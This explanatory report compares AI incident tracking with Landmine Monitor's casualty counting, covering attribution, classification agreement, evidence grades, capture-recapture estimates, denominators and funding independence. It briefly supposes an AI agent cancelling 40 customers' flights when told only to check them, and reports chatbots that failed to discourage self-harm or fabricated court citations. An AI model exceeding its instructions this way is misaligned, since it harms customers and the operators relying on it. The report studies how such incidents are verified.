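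Some events resist any tidy boundary. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and described several recurring kinds of ambiguity:

- **Time.** A discriminatory algorithm helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse families of benefits fraud. It is unclear when the algorithm first affected decisions, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care.
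- **Repetition.** The same car model may brake for no reason on many roads, and an investigation may group the crashes without giving details that would tell them apart.
- **Harm to society.** YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to name an individual whom this harmed.
- **Missing facts.** Nobody outside may know how the system was set up or how many people it affected, and sometimes nobody inside knows either.

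The guide now has conventions for some of these. For a long-running harm, editors use the earliest documented date on which someone suffered it. This keeps the records consistent, but the date of the first Dutch victim is no easier to find.

### Which system did it?

AI monitors are furthest behind those who trace weapons in attribution, which means establishing which actor or AI system caused an event. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* listed the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents. A mine usually has a recognisable shape and a rifle has a serial number, but a cloned voice on the telephone carries no obvious sign of which program made it.

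Even when everyone agrees which product was involved, it may have changed since the incident. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. A company can also replace a model, alter its hidden instructions or add a safeguard without changing what users see. A tester who tries the product a month after an incident may find nothing wrong because the company has already fixed the problem.

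The same version of a model can also give different answers to the same request, because language models usually generate text partly at random. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which eight models each classified the same incidents three times. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeated its classification 94% of the time on average, and the least consistent, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so 69% of the time.

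Failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence that it never happened. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 tries on average, and each try is independent. A tester who asks 100 times still has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing that answer, and needs about 300 tries to bring the chance below 5%. The tester must also reproduce the circumstances in which the question was asked, including the earlier conversation and any files or instructions the system had.

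A log made at the time avoids much of this problem, but the company usually holds it. Paeth and colleagues add that logs may record too little, and that someone may corrupt or destroy them. The developer may also lack information if a customer has adapted the model or connected it to other software. Compulsory reporting would therefore still miss some facts.

Even a complete log isn't enough to settle the AIID's but-for test. It might prove that an agent deleted a folder, but a monitor would still have to judge whether a tired employee with the same instructions would have deleted it too. The monitor should probably publish that judgment separately from the fact of the deletion.

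### Do people and software classify alike?

After editors accept an incident, someone still has to judge how serious it was and what kind of harm it caused. The same MIT update compared two human reviewers' ratings with each other and then with those of the eight models. The reviewers worked independently from the AIID's reports on ten incidents, without outside information, then agreed on a joint answer for each rating.

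For ratings on a scale, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa, which divides the disagreement between two raters by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. Each difference is squared, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the two humans was 0.31 on severity of harm, usually labelled "fair", and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, usually labelled "moderate".

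The kappa for severity may understate how much the human reviewers agreed. They rated each incident on ten types of harm, many of which probably didn't apply, and kappa can be low when most ratings fall in one category. Still, the reviewers had the same reports and the same instructions. If they differed this much on how bad an event was, a chart showing severe incidents rising by a few percentage points is weak evidence of a real increase.

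Several models matched or beat the human score on severity with their original instructions, but four of the eight did worse than chance on EU risk levels. The researchers then had Opus 4.6 study the models' mistakes and suggest clearer instructions. After that, Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classification schemes.

Two features of the study weaken that result somewhat. The researchers improved the instructions using the same ten incidents they used for the final test, and on most of the schemes one incident changes the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. They also compared the models with the humans' joint answers, but compared the humans with each other before discussion. Joint answers contain fewer slips, so they are probably easier to match. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking.

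According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's website, the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. That seems fair, but it is modest reassurance when the experts' own agreement score was 0.31. The comparison also covers only how the reports are read, so two experts and a model can all classify a false AIID report the same way and be wrong.

Paeth and colleagues found that repeatedly refining the definitions and examples in CSET's classification of AI harms reduced the differences between annotators but didn't remove them, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience. In another AIID scheme, which classifies the causes of failures, annotators are asked to mark each cause as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and give their reasons. A later editor can then see why someone chose a label and upgrade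 or downgrade it.

### An AI incident that the court did not find

A tracker can quote its source accurately and still get the case wrong. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which a lawyer's brief had cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted he or she hadn't checked enough and couldn't explain where the citations came from, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It did not determine how the false citations came about.

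Axis Intelligence, which runs a tracker of language model failures, listed the case among 48 documented incidents and recorded generative AI as the system involved. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), an article from the news service newswire.nz, compared this entry with the court's opinion and the tracker's published rules. Those rules exclude rulings that do not establish where false citations came from, so the case should not have been listed.

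The entry even reported the lawyer's denial correctly. Axis says its screening software must quote the source exactly, but an exact quotation shows only that the words are in the document, not that they support the category. The news service could not tell whether software or a human editor had made the mistake, and it had received no response from Axis.

The denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't used, either. Earlier in 2026 the same court considered a divorce case in which another lawyer's brief had errors in 57 of its 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026). That lawyer also denied using AI. In March, Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reported that the court had called the brief "potentially AI-generated". The legal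 website Divorce.law, citing a local television station, reports that the lawyer later admitted using AI in an affidavit. If this secondhand account is right, a tracker that listed AI as the established cause in March would have been correct, but it would not yet have had the evidence to support that listing.

New Mexico's highest court said that ChatGPT had fabricated police testimony and witnesses in a murder appeal, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, so a tracker can name the product and cite the court. For *State v. Smith*, it could at most list the case separately as suspected.

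### From a screenshot to a confirmed finding

A graded scale for AI claims could combine Airwars' labels with the Monitor's letters. Suppose that a screenshot on X appears to show an AI agent at a small travel agency cancelling 40 customers' flights, although its instructions were only to check them. The claim could rise through six grades:

| Grade | Evidence the monitor needs | What it could publish |
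|---|---|---|
| Untraced | The screenshot alone | Nothing that names the agency |
| Sourced | The original post and its date, the poster's identity, and the full conversation or a shared link to it | An employee alleges that an AI agent cancelled the flights |
| Harm corroborated | Cancellation notices from the airlines, and accounts from customers who don't know the employee | Customers lost their flights, and an employee blames an AI agent |
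| AI implicated | The agency's activity log, showing that the agent sent the cancellations, and the instructions it had at the time | An AI agent cancelled the flights |
| System identified | A model name and version in the log, matched with the supplier's records | The name of the product and its developer |
| Confirmed | An outside examiner with the full logs, a court or a regulator reaches the same conclusion, or the companies admit the facts | The finding, without "allegedly" |

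The AIID might open a record at the second grade if the employee's post described the harm clearly enough. Many claims would probably never get past the third, because customers can supply a cancellation notice but not the agency's log. A monitor could still publish these claims with the grade beside the title.

The monitor would write to the agency before naming it, and to the developer before naming the product. It would ask specific questions, such as which account sent the cancellations and whether anyone had approved them, and ask both companies to preserve their logs. It would record any refusal to answer but would not raise the grade because of it, since a company may keep quiet on legal advice even when the allegation is false.

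The agency might reply that an employee had run a cancellation script while signed in under the agent's account. If its log supported that, the monitor would have to drop the claim that the agent cancelled the flights, though the customers would still have been harmed. If the log was ambiguous, the monitor should label the claim "contested". The developer might say that the agency had given the agent far too much authority. That could shift blame to the agency, but the agent would still have cancelled the flights.

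If the developer admits that its agent sent the cancellations, the monitor can treat that as confirmed. But if the developer also says the fault was isolated, the monitor should attribute that claim to the company until someone independent has looked at the other logs.

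## Counting harms and estimating what is missed

Once a monitor has checked its cases, people want a total. This can be a recorded count, which is the number of cases the monitor has documented, or an estimate, which is a judgment about how many occurred, including those that nobody documented.

### Recorded and estimated casualties

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines recorded 6,279 casualties of mines and other leftover explosives in 2024. Of these people, 1,945 were killed and 4,325 were injured, and the campaign could not establish whether the other nine survived. Human Rights Watch reports a total of 6,929 for 2025, the highest since 2020. In the mid-2000s, however, the campaign estimated 15,000 to 20,000 casualties a year.

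The fairer figure to compare with 6,929 is the 7,328 casualties that Landmine Monitor (2006) recorded for 2005, and by that comparison the number has barely changed in twenty years. Comparing 6,929 with that old range would suggest a fall of more than half, but the range included casualties that nobody had reported. Even the two recorded figures aren't quite comparable, because the Monitor used to have far more local researchers and now depends more on media reports and conflict databases in some countries.

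The Monitor had good reason to think it was missing casualties. Many happen in remote places, far from a clinic or a telephone, and some governments and armies conceal theirs. Of the 58 countries with new mine casualties in 2005 and early 2006, only nine could supply a full year's data from all their mined regions. The Monitor also left out of its count reports that mentioned "several" victims without giving a number.

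The estimate of total casualties was weak, though. The Monitor published it as a range, without a calculation. If both that range and the count for 2005 were right, the Monitor was recording between 37% and 49% of all casualties. Landmine Monitor (2005) called the range likely but admitted that nobody could be certain. The next edition kept the range, although a footnote said that it perhaps ought to come down and that there was too little data from individual countries to produce a new one. Landmine Monitor (2007), which recorded 5,751 casualties for 2006, concluded that the range probably no longer held.

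### How published totals change

In June 2026, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor published preliminary casualty figures for 2025, with Syria first at 1,602 and Myanmar second at 745. The Monitor noted that Myanmar's figure came from a single source, the UN children's agency UNICEF. By November the Monitor had added its other sources and Myanmar's total was 1,891, ABC News reported. Myanmar was again the worst-affected country, and its casualties had fallen only 7% from 2,029 the year before, not the 63% implied by the preliminary figure.

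Nigeria's casualty figure depended on definitions as well as sources. The Monitor took its preliminary count of 296 from a database of conflict events, while Nigeria declared 577 in its Article 7 report. A UN dashboard also gave 577 but showed that a third of the incidents were airstrikes or artillery fire, which the Monitor does not count. If those incidents caused a typical number of casualties each, removing them would leave about 385. The difference in definition probably explains about two-thirds of the gap, and most of the rest seems to be casualties that the Monitor's source missed.

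A monitor's count can also rise because it searched harder. In 2006 the Monitor reported that casualties worldwide had grown by 721, or 11%, from 6,607 in 2004 to 7,328 in 2005. Russia had the largest increase, from 6 to 305, which the Monitor explained was mainly because its researchers had read more Russian-language sources. A year later it cut the 2005 total to 6,873. If the 2004 total stayed the same, the increase shrinks to 266, which is less than Russia's increase alone. Casualties did rise in some countries that year, including Colombia, but the worldwide trend might have been flat or even falling.

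When a country stops collecting data, its situation can appear to improve. The Monitor suspected that this had happened in Angola, Burundi and Rwanda, and it published these doubts beside the figures. It also corrected old totals, for example raising the 2004 total from 6,521 to 6,607. These revisions are a reason to trust the Monitor more, but they also mean that anyone drawing a trend should take the figures for all years from the latest edition.

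### The 100 million buried mines

The best-known landmine statistic of the 1990s was that more than 100 million mines lay buried around the world. *Antipersonnel landmines* (Giannou, 1997) listed it among the "fictions" about mines, although Chris Giannou had coordinated the medical side of the Red Cross campaign to ban them. Giannou objected that nobody knew the number and that it hardly mattered, because a square kilometre of Angolan farmland is useless to a farmer whether it holds ten mines or ten million.

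The US State Department lowered its estimate in September 1998 from 80–110 million mines to 60–70 million, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *New US Estimate of Scale of Landmines Crisis* (1998). Eric Newsom, a senior official there, said that until a few years earlier "people were making best guesses" with very little practical experience. Landmine Monitor (2005) later reported that estimates of 100 million or more "have been discredited".

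A frightening number may help a campaign get attention, but the estimate of 100 million mines also made the problem look hopeless. Human Rights Watch recalled in 1999 that, in the mid-1990s, the UN and the US government had estimated that about 2.5 million mines were laid each year and only 80,000 cleared. At that pace, clearing 100 million mines would take 1,250 years even if nobody laid another. The lower estimate then encouraged too much optimism. Karl Inderfurth, the US envoy for demining, predicted in 1998 that the world could solve the problem by 2010.

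Inderfurth argued more convincingly that the best measures were the number of victims and the area of land that people could not use. Mine clearance organisations largely adopted the second measure, which surveyors can check on site. Their checks reduced some estimates sharply. The figure for Kosovo fell from 360 square kilometres to about 37, and a survey in Afghanistan cut the suspected area from 1,300 square kilometres to 715. In Cambodia, a survey had found more than 4,500 square kilometres of hazardous land, but a later evaluation judged that only about 460 needed clearing. Others worried that the same survey had missed many minefields, so it may have greatly overstated the total area and still left mined land off the map.

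### Why AI incident counts rise

AI incident counts are rising. The OECD monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards in mid-2026 and about 19,660 by early December, an increase of roughly a third. The AI Incident Database has also been adding records faster.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates three things that such counts mix together. They can be written as a product:

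recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Suppose that people use a product twice as much as last year, that each use is 25% less likely to cause harm, and that journalists and editors are 50% more likely to record a harm when it occurs. The number of recorded harms would be 2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.25 times last year's, even though each use has become safer.

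The chance of recording a harm can change a lot without anyone noticing. The framework describes six filters between a harm and a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and report it. Whoever maintains the database then has to pick up the report and judge it in scope. If 70% of cases passed each filter, about 12% would reach the database. If 75% passed each filter, about 18% would, so the count would grow by about half even if the number of harms stayed the same.

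More editing has a similar effect. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. With so few people, one enthusiast who joins or quits can change the trend. Changes in reporters' interests also affect the count. The database's analysis of its own archive found that reports on self-driving cars grew rapidly after 2018. Either more cars on the road or more reporters writing about them would produce that growth.

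### Seventy-seven entries, three cases

The framework's test case is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. Its researchers found 8 matching US entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold rise in entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but its count of harms was misleading for another reason. Its matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but when a language model estimated how many instances of harm those entries described, the total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several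 platforms. The apparent increase therefore came largely from someone publishing a statistic about a problem that already existed.

For researchers who count incidents, the framework has three pieces of advice:

- Check how each database defines an incident, because the definitions differ.
- Expect the OECD monitor to split some incidents into several entries, since articles about one event can appear months or years apart.
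- Look out for entries that cover a whole pattern or a cluster of events. The OECD monitor often includes general stories of this kind, and the AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title.

According to the framework, a database with some double counting probably still gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of AI harm, because so many cases go unreported. That is plausible for harmful chatbot conversations, which hardly ever make the news. It is much less safe for rare, widely reported events such as deaths in driverless taxis, where duplicates could easily push the count above the true number.

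### Shares of coverage

In its February 2026 paper on trends, the OECD avoided some of these problems by tracking each theme's share of the coverage over time. Its 14 themes included synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy.

Using shares removes any growth that affects all themes equally. If newspapers publish three times as many stories about AI failures, every theme triples and the shares stay the same. Shares therefore let the OECD see that attention has moved from one subject to another without working out why the total grew.

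But a share can fall while the problem gets worse. Suppose 20 of 100 reports concern health one year and 30 of 300 the next. Health's share has halved, from 20% to 10%, even though the number of health reports has risen by half. A wave of deepfake stories would be enough to cause that fall in share. The OECD carefully describes themes whose share has fallen as getting "comparatively less coverage", and says on its methodology page that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. A minister cannot use the shares to find out whether AI is harming more patients.

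### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases nobody has recorded. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what fraction is marked. Epidemiologists do the same with overlapping lists of patients. The framework cites a 1993 epidemiology paper on the method, although the framework itself estimates harm in a different way.

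Here is an example with invented numbers. One database lists 400 AI incidents from a particular year and another lists 300, and 60 incidents appear in both. The first database therefore contains 60 of the second one's 300, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should contain about 20% of those too. Since 20% of the total is 400, the total is 2,000:

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

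Together the lists contain 640 different incidents (400 + 300 − 60), so the estimate implies that both missed another 1,360.

The method assumes that appearing in one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. It also assumes that both lists cover the same kinds of event over the same period, and that the analyst correctly identifies which incidents appear in both. AI databases are likely to violate several of these assumptions. The table starts from the same example, with a true total of 2,000, and changes one thing at a time.

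| What goes wrong | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 × 300 / 60 | 2,000 |
| Both lists draw on the same newspapers, which covered only 800 of the incidents | 400 × 300 / 150 | 800 |
| The analyst fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents | 400 × 300 / 40 | 3,000 |
| The second list also contains 100 duplicates that match nothing | 400 × 400 / 60 | 2,667 |

The problem in the second row is the most serious for news-based trackers. If newspapers covered 800 incidents, the first list has half of them and the second has 37.5%, so by chance alone they should share 18.75%, or 150. The formula then returns 800, even if the true total is 20,000, because an incident that no newspaper covered cannot appear in either list. Editors of both databases are also especially likely to notice dramatic stories, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further.

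Matching errors mostly push the estimate up. The OECD monitor tends to split one incident into several entries, which lengthens its list, and an analyst may miss a match when two databases describe the same event under different titles and dates. These errors can also hide the first problem. If the lists shared 150 incidents but the analyst recognised only 60, the estimate would again be 2,000, and it would be correct only by luck.

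There seems to be no published figure for how many incidents appear in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor. The framework says only that their sources probably overlap substantially. Until somebody matches the entries one by one, any estimate of this kind for AI incidents would be guesswork. Even then, an estimate from these two databases would probably be too low.

Similar totals from different recorders don't show that the counts are nearly complete, so they can't replace matching individual cases. For Ukraine in 2024, the Monitor recorded 293 casualties and the UN human rights office recorded 283. For Yemen, the Monitor recorded 265 and a separate monitoring project recorded 260. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines concluded that all these recorders face the same shortage of data and miss many of the same people.

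The estimate depends on how many people appear on both Ukrainian lists, so the totals alone are not enough. The formula would give about 330 casualties if the lists had 250 people in common, but about 830 if they had 100. Comparing names would show the overlap, but the estimate would still be unreliable if both lists came from the same press reports.

A better second list would come from a source that journalists have little influence over. This could be hospital admissions for mines, and might be insurance claims, complaints to a regulator or a public survey for AI. With three or more lists, analysts can also test whether some overlap suspiciously often, which is impossible with two.

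### What to divide by

Even with a perfect count of harms, a monitor needs a denominator to tell whether something has become more dangerous. The denominator measures how many opportunities there were for the harm to occur.

Mine casualties in Syria rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025. That increase of 587 equals about 90% of the net rise in the worldwide total. ABC News reported that civilians were returning on a large scale after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Many more people were walking and farming on land that was already mined. The risk to each person may not have risen, but a clearance agency still had to deal with 587 more victims. The number of casualties and the risk per person are both useful, but for different decisions.

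Driverless taxis are one of the few AI products whose use is well measured, in miles driven. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, announced its first 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and had passed 200 million by February 2026. Its cumulative number of crashes would have roughly doubled in those seven months even if the cars were as safe as before. Companies also have to report crashes to a US regulator, so researchers can calculate crashes per mile.

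For most AI systems nobody outside the company knows how often people use them, and researchers have to piece the denominator together. The framework does this for its chatbot example. It begins with a precise question: among US conversations in which people seek support over suicide or self-harm, in how many does the chatbot encourage it or fail to discourage it? The calculation then goes as follows:

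1. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, the researchers estimate that US weekly users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
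3. OpenAI's published tests suggest that its default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20%, and then 8% from October. That gives about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Under the framework, this pattern is "mitigating". Allowing for rough uncertainty in the inputs, the probability of that label is 58.6%, and the chance that both use and the rate of harm are growing is 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% is the chance that one of the trends is too flat to classify.

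The calculation is useful because readers can challenge every step, and some steps are weak. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates. Dividing by the number of conversations again largely reverses that step, leaving an average of OpenAI's own failure rates. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends on the accuracy of one company's tests of its own product. OpenAI also ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones was probably lower and the totals in the millions may be too high.

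The choice of denominator can also hide harm to the people most at risk. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use companion apps such as Character.AI, whose safeguards may differ greatly from ChatGPT's. A falling rate across all users could conceal a rising rate among 15-year-olds. A monitor would need usage figures by age and product to detect this, and the companies hold those figures.

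Rates of deliberate misuse are even harder to estimate. For voice-cloning fraud, the obvious denominator is the number of people criminals tried to deceive, but criminals don't disclose that number, and people who hang up on a cloned voice seldom report the call. The framework instead uses a general population figure, which it describes as a weak denominator. It does not classify the trend for deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

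## Funding, independence and working relations with governments

Governments pay for much of Landmine Monitor's work, although its job is to monitor them. Mary Wareham wrote in 2006, in a chapter of Borrie and Martin Randin's book, that the yearly report had operated on a budget of more than US$1 million since it began in 1999. Nearly all its named donors have been states or bodies that states set up.

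| Edition | Governments that gave | Other donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 7 | Open Society Institute, a private foundation | $1,138,713 |
| 2004 | 16 | European Commission and UNICEF | $1,955,629 |
| 2025 | 9, and the Holy See | Private donors, unnamed | Not given in the donor list |

The two totals include pledges. Half of the governments that paid for the 2004 edition were no longer listed as donors by November 2025, including Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. With fewer donors, losing any one of them would harm the Monitor more.

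The Monitor and its parent, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), publicly challenged governments that funded them, which suggests that donors could not buy gentle treatment. Turkey helped pay for the 2004 edition, five years after the first report had named it as an apparent user of mines. By 2006 the ICBL was pressing five countries that together held nearly a third of all retained mines, including two donors, Turkey with 16,000 mines and Sweden with 14,798. At about the same time, the Monitor was questioning the "indirect support" that Australia, another donor, gave to allies that use mines.

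Funding evidently did not prevent publication in those cases. But they are only the cases that were published, and outsiders would not know if an editor had dropped a story to avoid upsetting a donor.

### Keeping donors out of the text

The United States puts unusual limits on how its money can be used. In the 2025 edition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines notes that US funds were specifically for research on contamination, casualties, clearance, risk education, help for victims, and funding. They did not cover research on ban policy, which includes who uses, makes, stockpiles and transfers mines. The United States has never joined the treaty, and in November 2024 it approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

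Either the US government or the Monitor might have wanted this restriction. It keeps the US government from paying for criticism of its own weapons policy and protects the Monitor from the suspicion that the government edits that criticism. But it doesn't completely separate US money from the work on ban policy. If US money pays for casualty research, the Monitor can spend more of other donors' money on ban policy, and a sudden US withdrawal would leave less for both.

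The report includes a disclaimer that its supporters are not responsible for the content and don't necessarily endorse it. This probably helps the donors more than the readers. A Norwegian diplomat can tell an offended colleague that Norway did not write the report, but the disclaimer doesn't show readers who edited it.

Five NGOs sit on the committee that reviews the Monitor's publications: the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines, DanChurchAid, Human Rights Watch, Humanity & Inclusion, and Mines Action Canada. No donor government has a seat. Mark Hiznay, one of the Monitor's ban-policy authors, represents Human Rights Watch, which has a policy of refusing government money.

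Hiznay's membership also shows a weakness of the committee, because Hiznay helped write the report it reviews. The leaders of the editorial team are members too, and the committee answers to the campaign's board. Such a group can resist pressure from a donor and catch factual errors such as a wrong date, but it is less likely to notice an assumption that every campaigner shares. A retired army engineer or a lawyer from a country outside the treaty might be more likely to notice one.

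Some reviewers also have a financial interest in the subject. DanChurchAid and Humanity & Inclusion run mine action programmes that depend partly on donors, and the Monitor reports how much donors give and how much work remains.

The last safeguard is a division of labour. The Monitor mainly publishes facts, while the ICBL draws the conclusions and makes the demands, and the two have separate decision-making structures. A diplomat can therefore quote a stockpile figure from the Monitor without endorsing the campaign's demands. However, the same person may collect a figure for the Monitor and later use it in campaigning, and Wareham concedes that the distinction between the two roles can confuse outsiders.

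### Why anyone believes an NGO

Readers usually cannot check NGOs' claims for themselves, such as a report of a minefield in Angola. Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein address this problem in their book *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs*. Its opening chapter, *Beyond virtue* (2012), observes that the public relies largely on NGOs' own reports of what they have done. People tend to believe these reports because they think of NGOs as virtuous. But many NGOs are now large organisations with the usual faults of bureaucracies, and audiences sometimes want more than good intentions.

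The closing chapter, *Credibility and compromises* (2012), describes what NGOs do to reassure them:

- They appeal to values that they share with their audience.
- They set up governing bodies that limit conflicts of interest.
- They open their finances to inspection.
- They become more professional and join communities of similar organisations.
- When outsiders can't easily see their results, they spend money on something visible. Rugmark, which certified carpets made without child labour, built schools.

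The chapter also describes monitors that failed to convince. Election observers from authoritarian countries who approve every vote have little influence on people trying to promote democracy. Manufacturers backed Kaleen, another label for hand-woven rugs, and it struggled to win over consumers.

The Monitor depends on money from the governments it monitors, but most of its donors want scrutiny of other countries, unlike Kaleen's backers, who wanted a favourable verdict on their own rugs. Norway had destroyed its stockpile before the treaty was signed, so it risked little by paying researchers to count other countries' mines. This arrangement works as long as most donors are not among the worst offenders. It would work much less well if the main suspects supplied most of the money, as could easily happen with AI.

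The Monitor's record on the book's other tests is uneven. It shares the values of governments that have banned mines, but not those of armies that consider them useful. Even so, Myanmar, whose army lays mines, wrote in 1999 that the report was "impressive both in its scope and coverage". It is easy to write a polite letter, so this is weak evidence, though stronger than praise from a supporter of the ban such as Canada.

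The 2025 edition lists its government donors but not how much each gave, so readers cannot tell whether one of them supplied half the budget. It does not name its private donors.

The Monitor does best on visible effort. Several of the campaign's founding members cleared mines or treated survivors for a living. Steffen Kongstad, then a senior official in Norway's foreign ministry, wrote in 2002 that the campaigners had authority with governments because they had seen the damage for themselves. His comment appeared in *NGOs as Partners*, a journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR.

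### Researchers who are also campaigners

The obvious objection to the Monitor is that most of its researchers campaign to abolish the weapons they report on, so they might exaggerate the harm or believe a weak allegation because it suits them.

The Monitor kept publishing its high estimate of yearly casualties after its editors began to doubt it, though it also published their doubts.

Campaigners for a treaty can also be biased the other way, towards playing down violations, because they need to show that the treaty works. A confirmed case of mine-laying by a state party would have embarrassed the campaign as well as the state. The Monitor may have been scrupulous, or a little protective of the treaty, when it called its evidence against Uganda "serious" but not "definitive".

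Either bias has less effect where the accused can easily prove the Monitor wrong. A government that has destroyed its stockpile can produce the records and invite people to inspect the depot. It has no similar way to prove that the editors were wrong to give its case far more space than its neighbour's.

Wareham writes that combining research and advocacy also exhausted many of the campaign's members, which made the research less probing and the advocacy less effective. Most members earned little or nothing from the work. The 2004 budget could not have paid for a separate professional staff in every country. Divided among that year's 110 researchers, it comes to less than $18,000 each, even with nothing set aside for editing, translation or printing.

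Kongstad raised the separate problem of accountability. Elected governments answer to voters, but an NGO generally answers only to like-minded supporters and perhaps to its funders, and Kongstad asked whom the funders answered to. Kongstad also warned that NGOs would lose credibility and effectiveness if they got too close to governments.

Kongstad and the campaigners were already fairly close. Kongstad's government had funded the Monitor since its first edition, and a photograph from the 1997 negotiations shows Kongstad beside three leading campaigners, including Wareham. Norway and the Netherlands, both Monitor donors, later financed the project that published Wareham's assessment of the Monitor. Wareham is frank in it about several failures. But much of the praise for the Monitor comes from people who built it or paid for it, so the corrections that accused governments made after reading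 it are better evidence of its quality.

### A place in the treaty's meetings

The campaign to ban landmines took part in talks with governments before there was a treaty. Canada invited it as a full participant to the October 1996 conference in Ottawa that set out the path to a ban, Jody Williams recalls in UNODA (2019), an anniversary volume from the UN's disarmament office. At some of the meetings that followed, NGOs could not attend every working session, so some governments included campaigners in their own delegations.

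The treaty's preamble recognises the ICBL's efforts by name, which Wareham describes as unique in an international treaty, but this recognition confers no powers. The articles on meetings provide only that relevant NGOs "may be invited" as observers, and the treaty does not mention the Monitor, which the campaign created after the treaty was signed.

In practice, the campaign had much more access than this wording gave it. It took part in the committees that met between the annual meetings, and states set up informal working groups at its urging. Belgium led the group on reporting, Norway led one on raising money, and Canada led one on persuading more countries to join, which used the Monitor's report as its baseline. Juan Carlos Ruan, who directs the treaty's small support unit, writes in the UNODA volume that other conventions often have no comparable dialogue with civil society.

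NGOs had a very different experience with biological weapons. In the same issue of UNIDIR's journal, David Atwood of the Quaker United Nations Office describes watching from the public gallery in Geneva on 25 July 2001 as the US delegation rejected a draft protocol to strengthen the ban on those weapons. The rejection ended six and a half years of negotiations, and the NGO representatives around Atwood had been spectators for most of that time.

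Campaigners who attend treaty meetings can question a delegation and hear its answer, as happened with the 170,344 mines Ecuador retained. But those who want to attend the next year have a reason to stay on reasonable terms with everyone. The treaty encourages this, since it commits its members to consult and cooperate over compliance, and its provisions for fact-finding missions come only later in the text.

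The campaign sometimes confronted governments openly. When Angolan officials admitted that their forces had laid mines after signing the treaty, the ICBL told them that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose, even before ratifying it. It condemned Angola in the press and in front of other governments. But Angola's forces kept using mines until the peace agreements of April 2002, and Wareham accepts that the case shows the limits of public shaming. Other accused signatories were more forthcoming. Sudan described how it was instructing its troops about the ban, and Burundi several times invited outsiders to investigate.

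### What cooperation obtained from Uganda and Yemen

Uganda's case shows that a government can cooperate and still avoid scrutiny. Uganda agreed to investigate the allegations about Kisangani, which gave other states parties a reason to wait. By the time it announced that its report would stay secret, the fighting was long over, and the campaign had no way to get the document.

The campaign's patience did bring some results, as Uganda stayed in the treaty, kept answering questions at meetings, and later reduced the number of mines it retained for training. But the public never learned who had laid mines at Kisangani, whether Ugandan troops had done so, or on whose orders.

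In December 2005 the International Court of Justice ruled on Uganda's wider conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, finding that Uganda had unlawfully used force there, occupied the Ituri region and violated human rights. Unlike the campaign, which could only keep asking, the court could weigh the evidence and publish its findings whether or not Uganda liked them.

In November 2013, after a Human Rights Watch investigation that year and pressure from the campaign, Yemen's government acknowledged a violation of the treaty. It seems to have been the first state party to do so. During the 2011 uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, Republican Guard units had laid antipersonnel mines around their positions at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital, Sana'a, and villagers were killed and injured. Yemen had belonged to the treaty since it took effect and had reported destroying the last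 of its stockpile in 2002, so these mines should not have existed.

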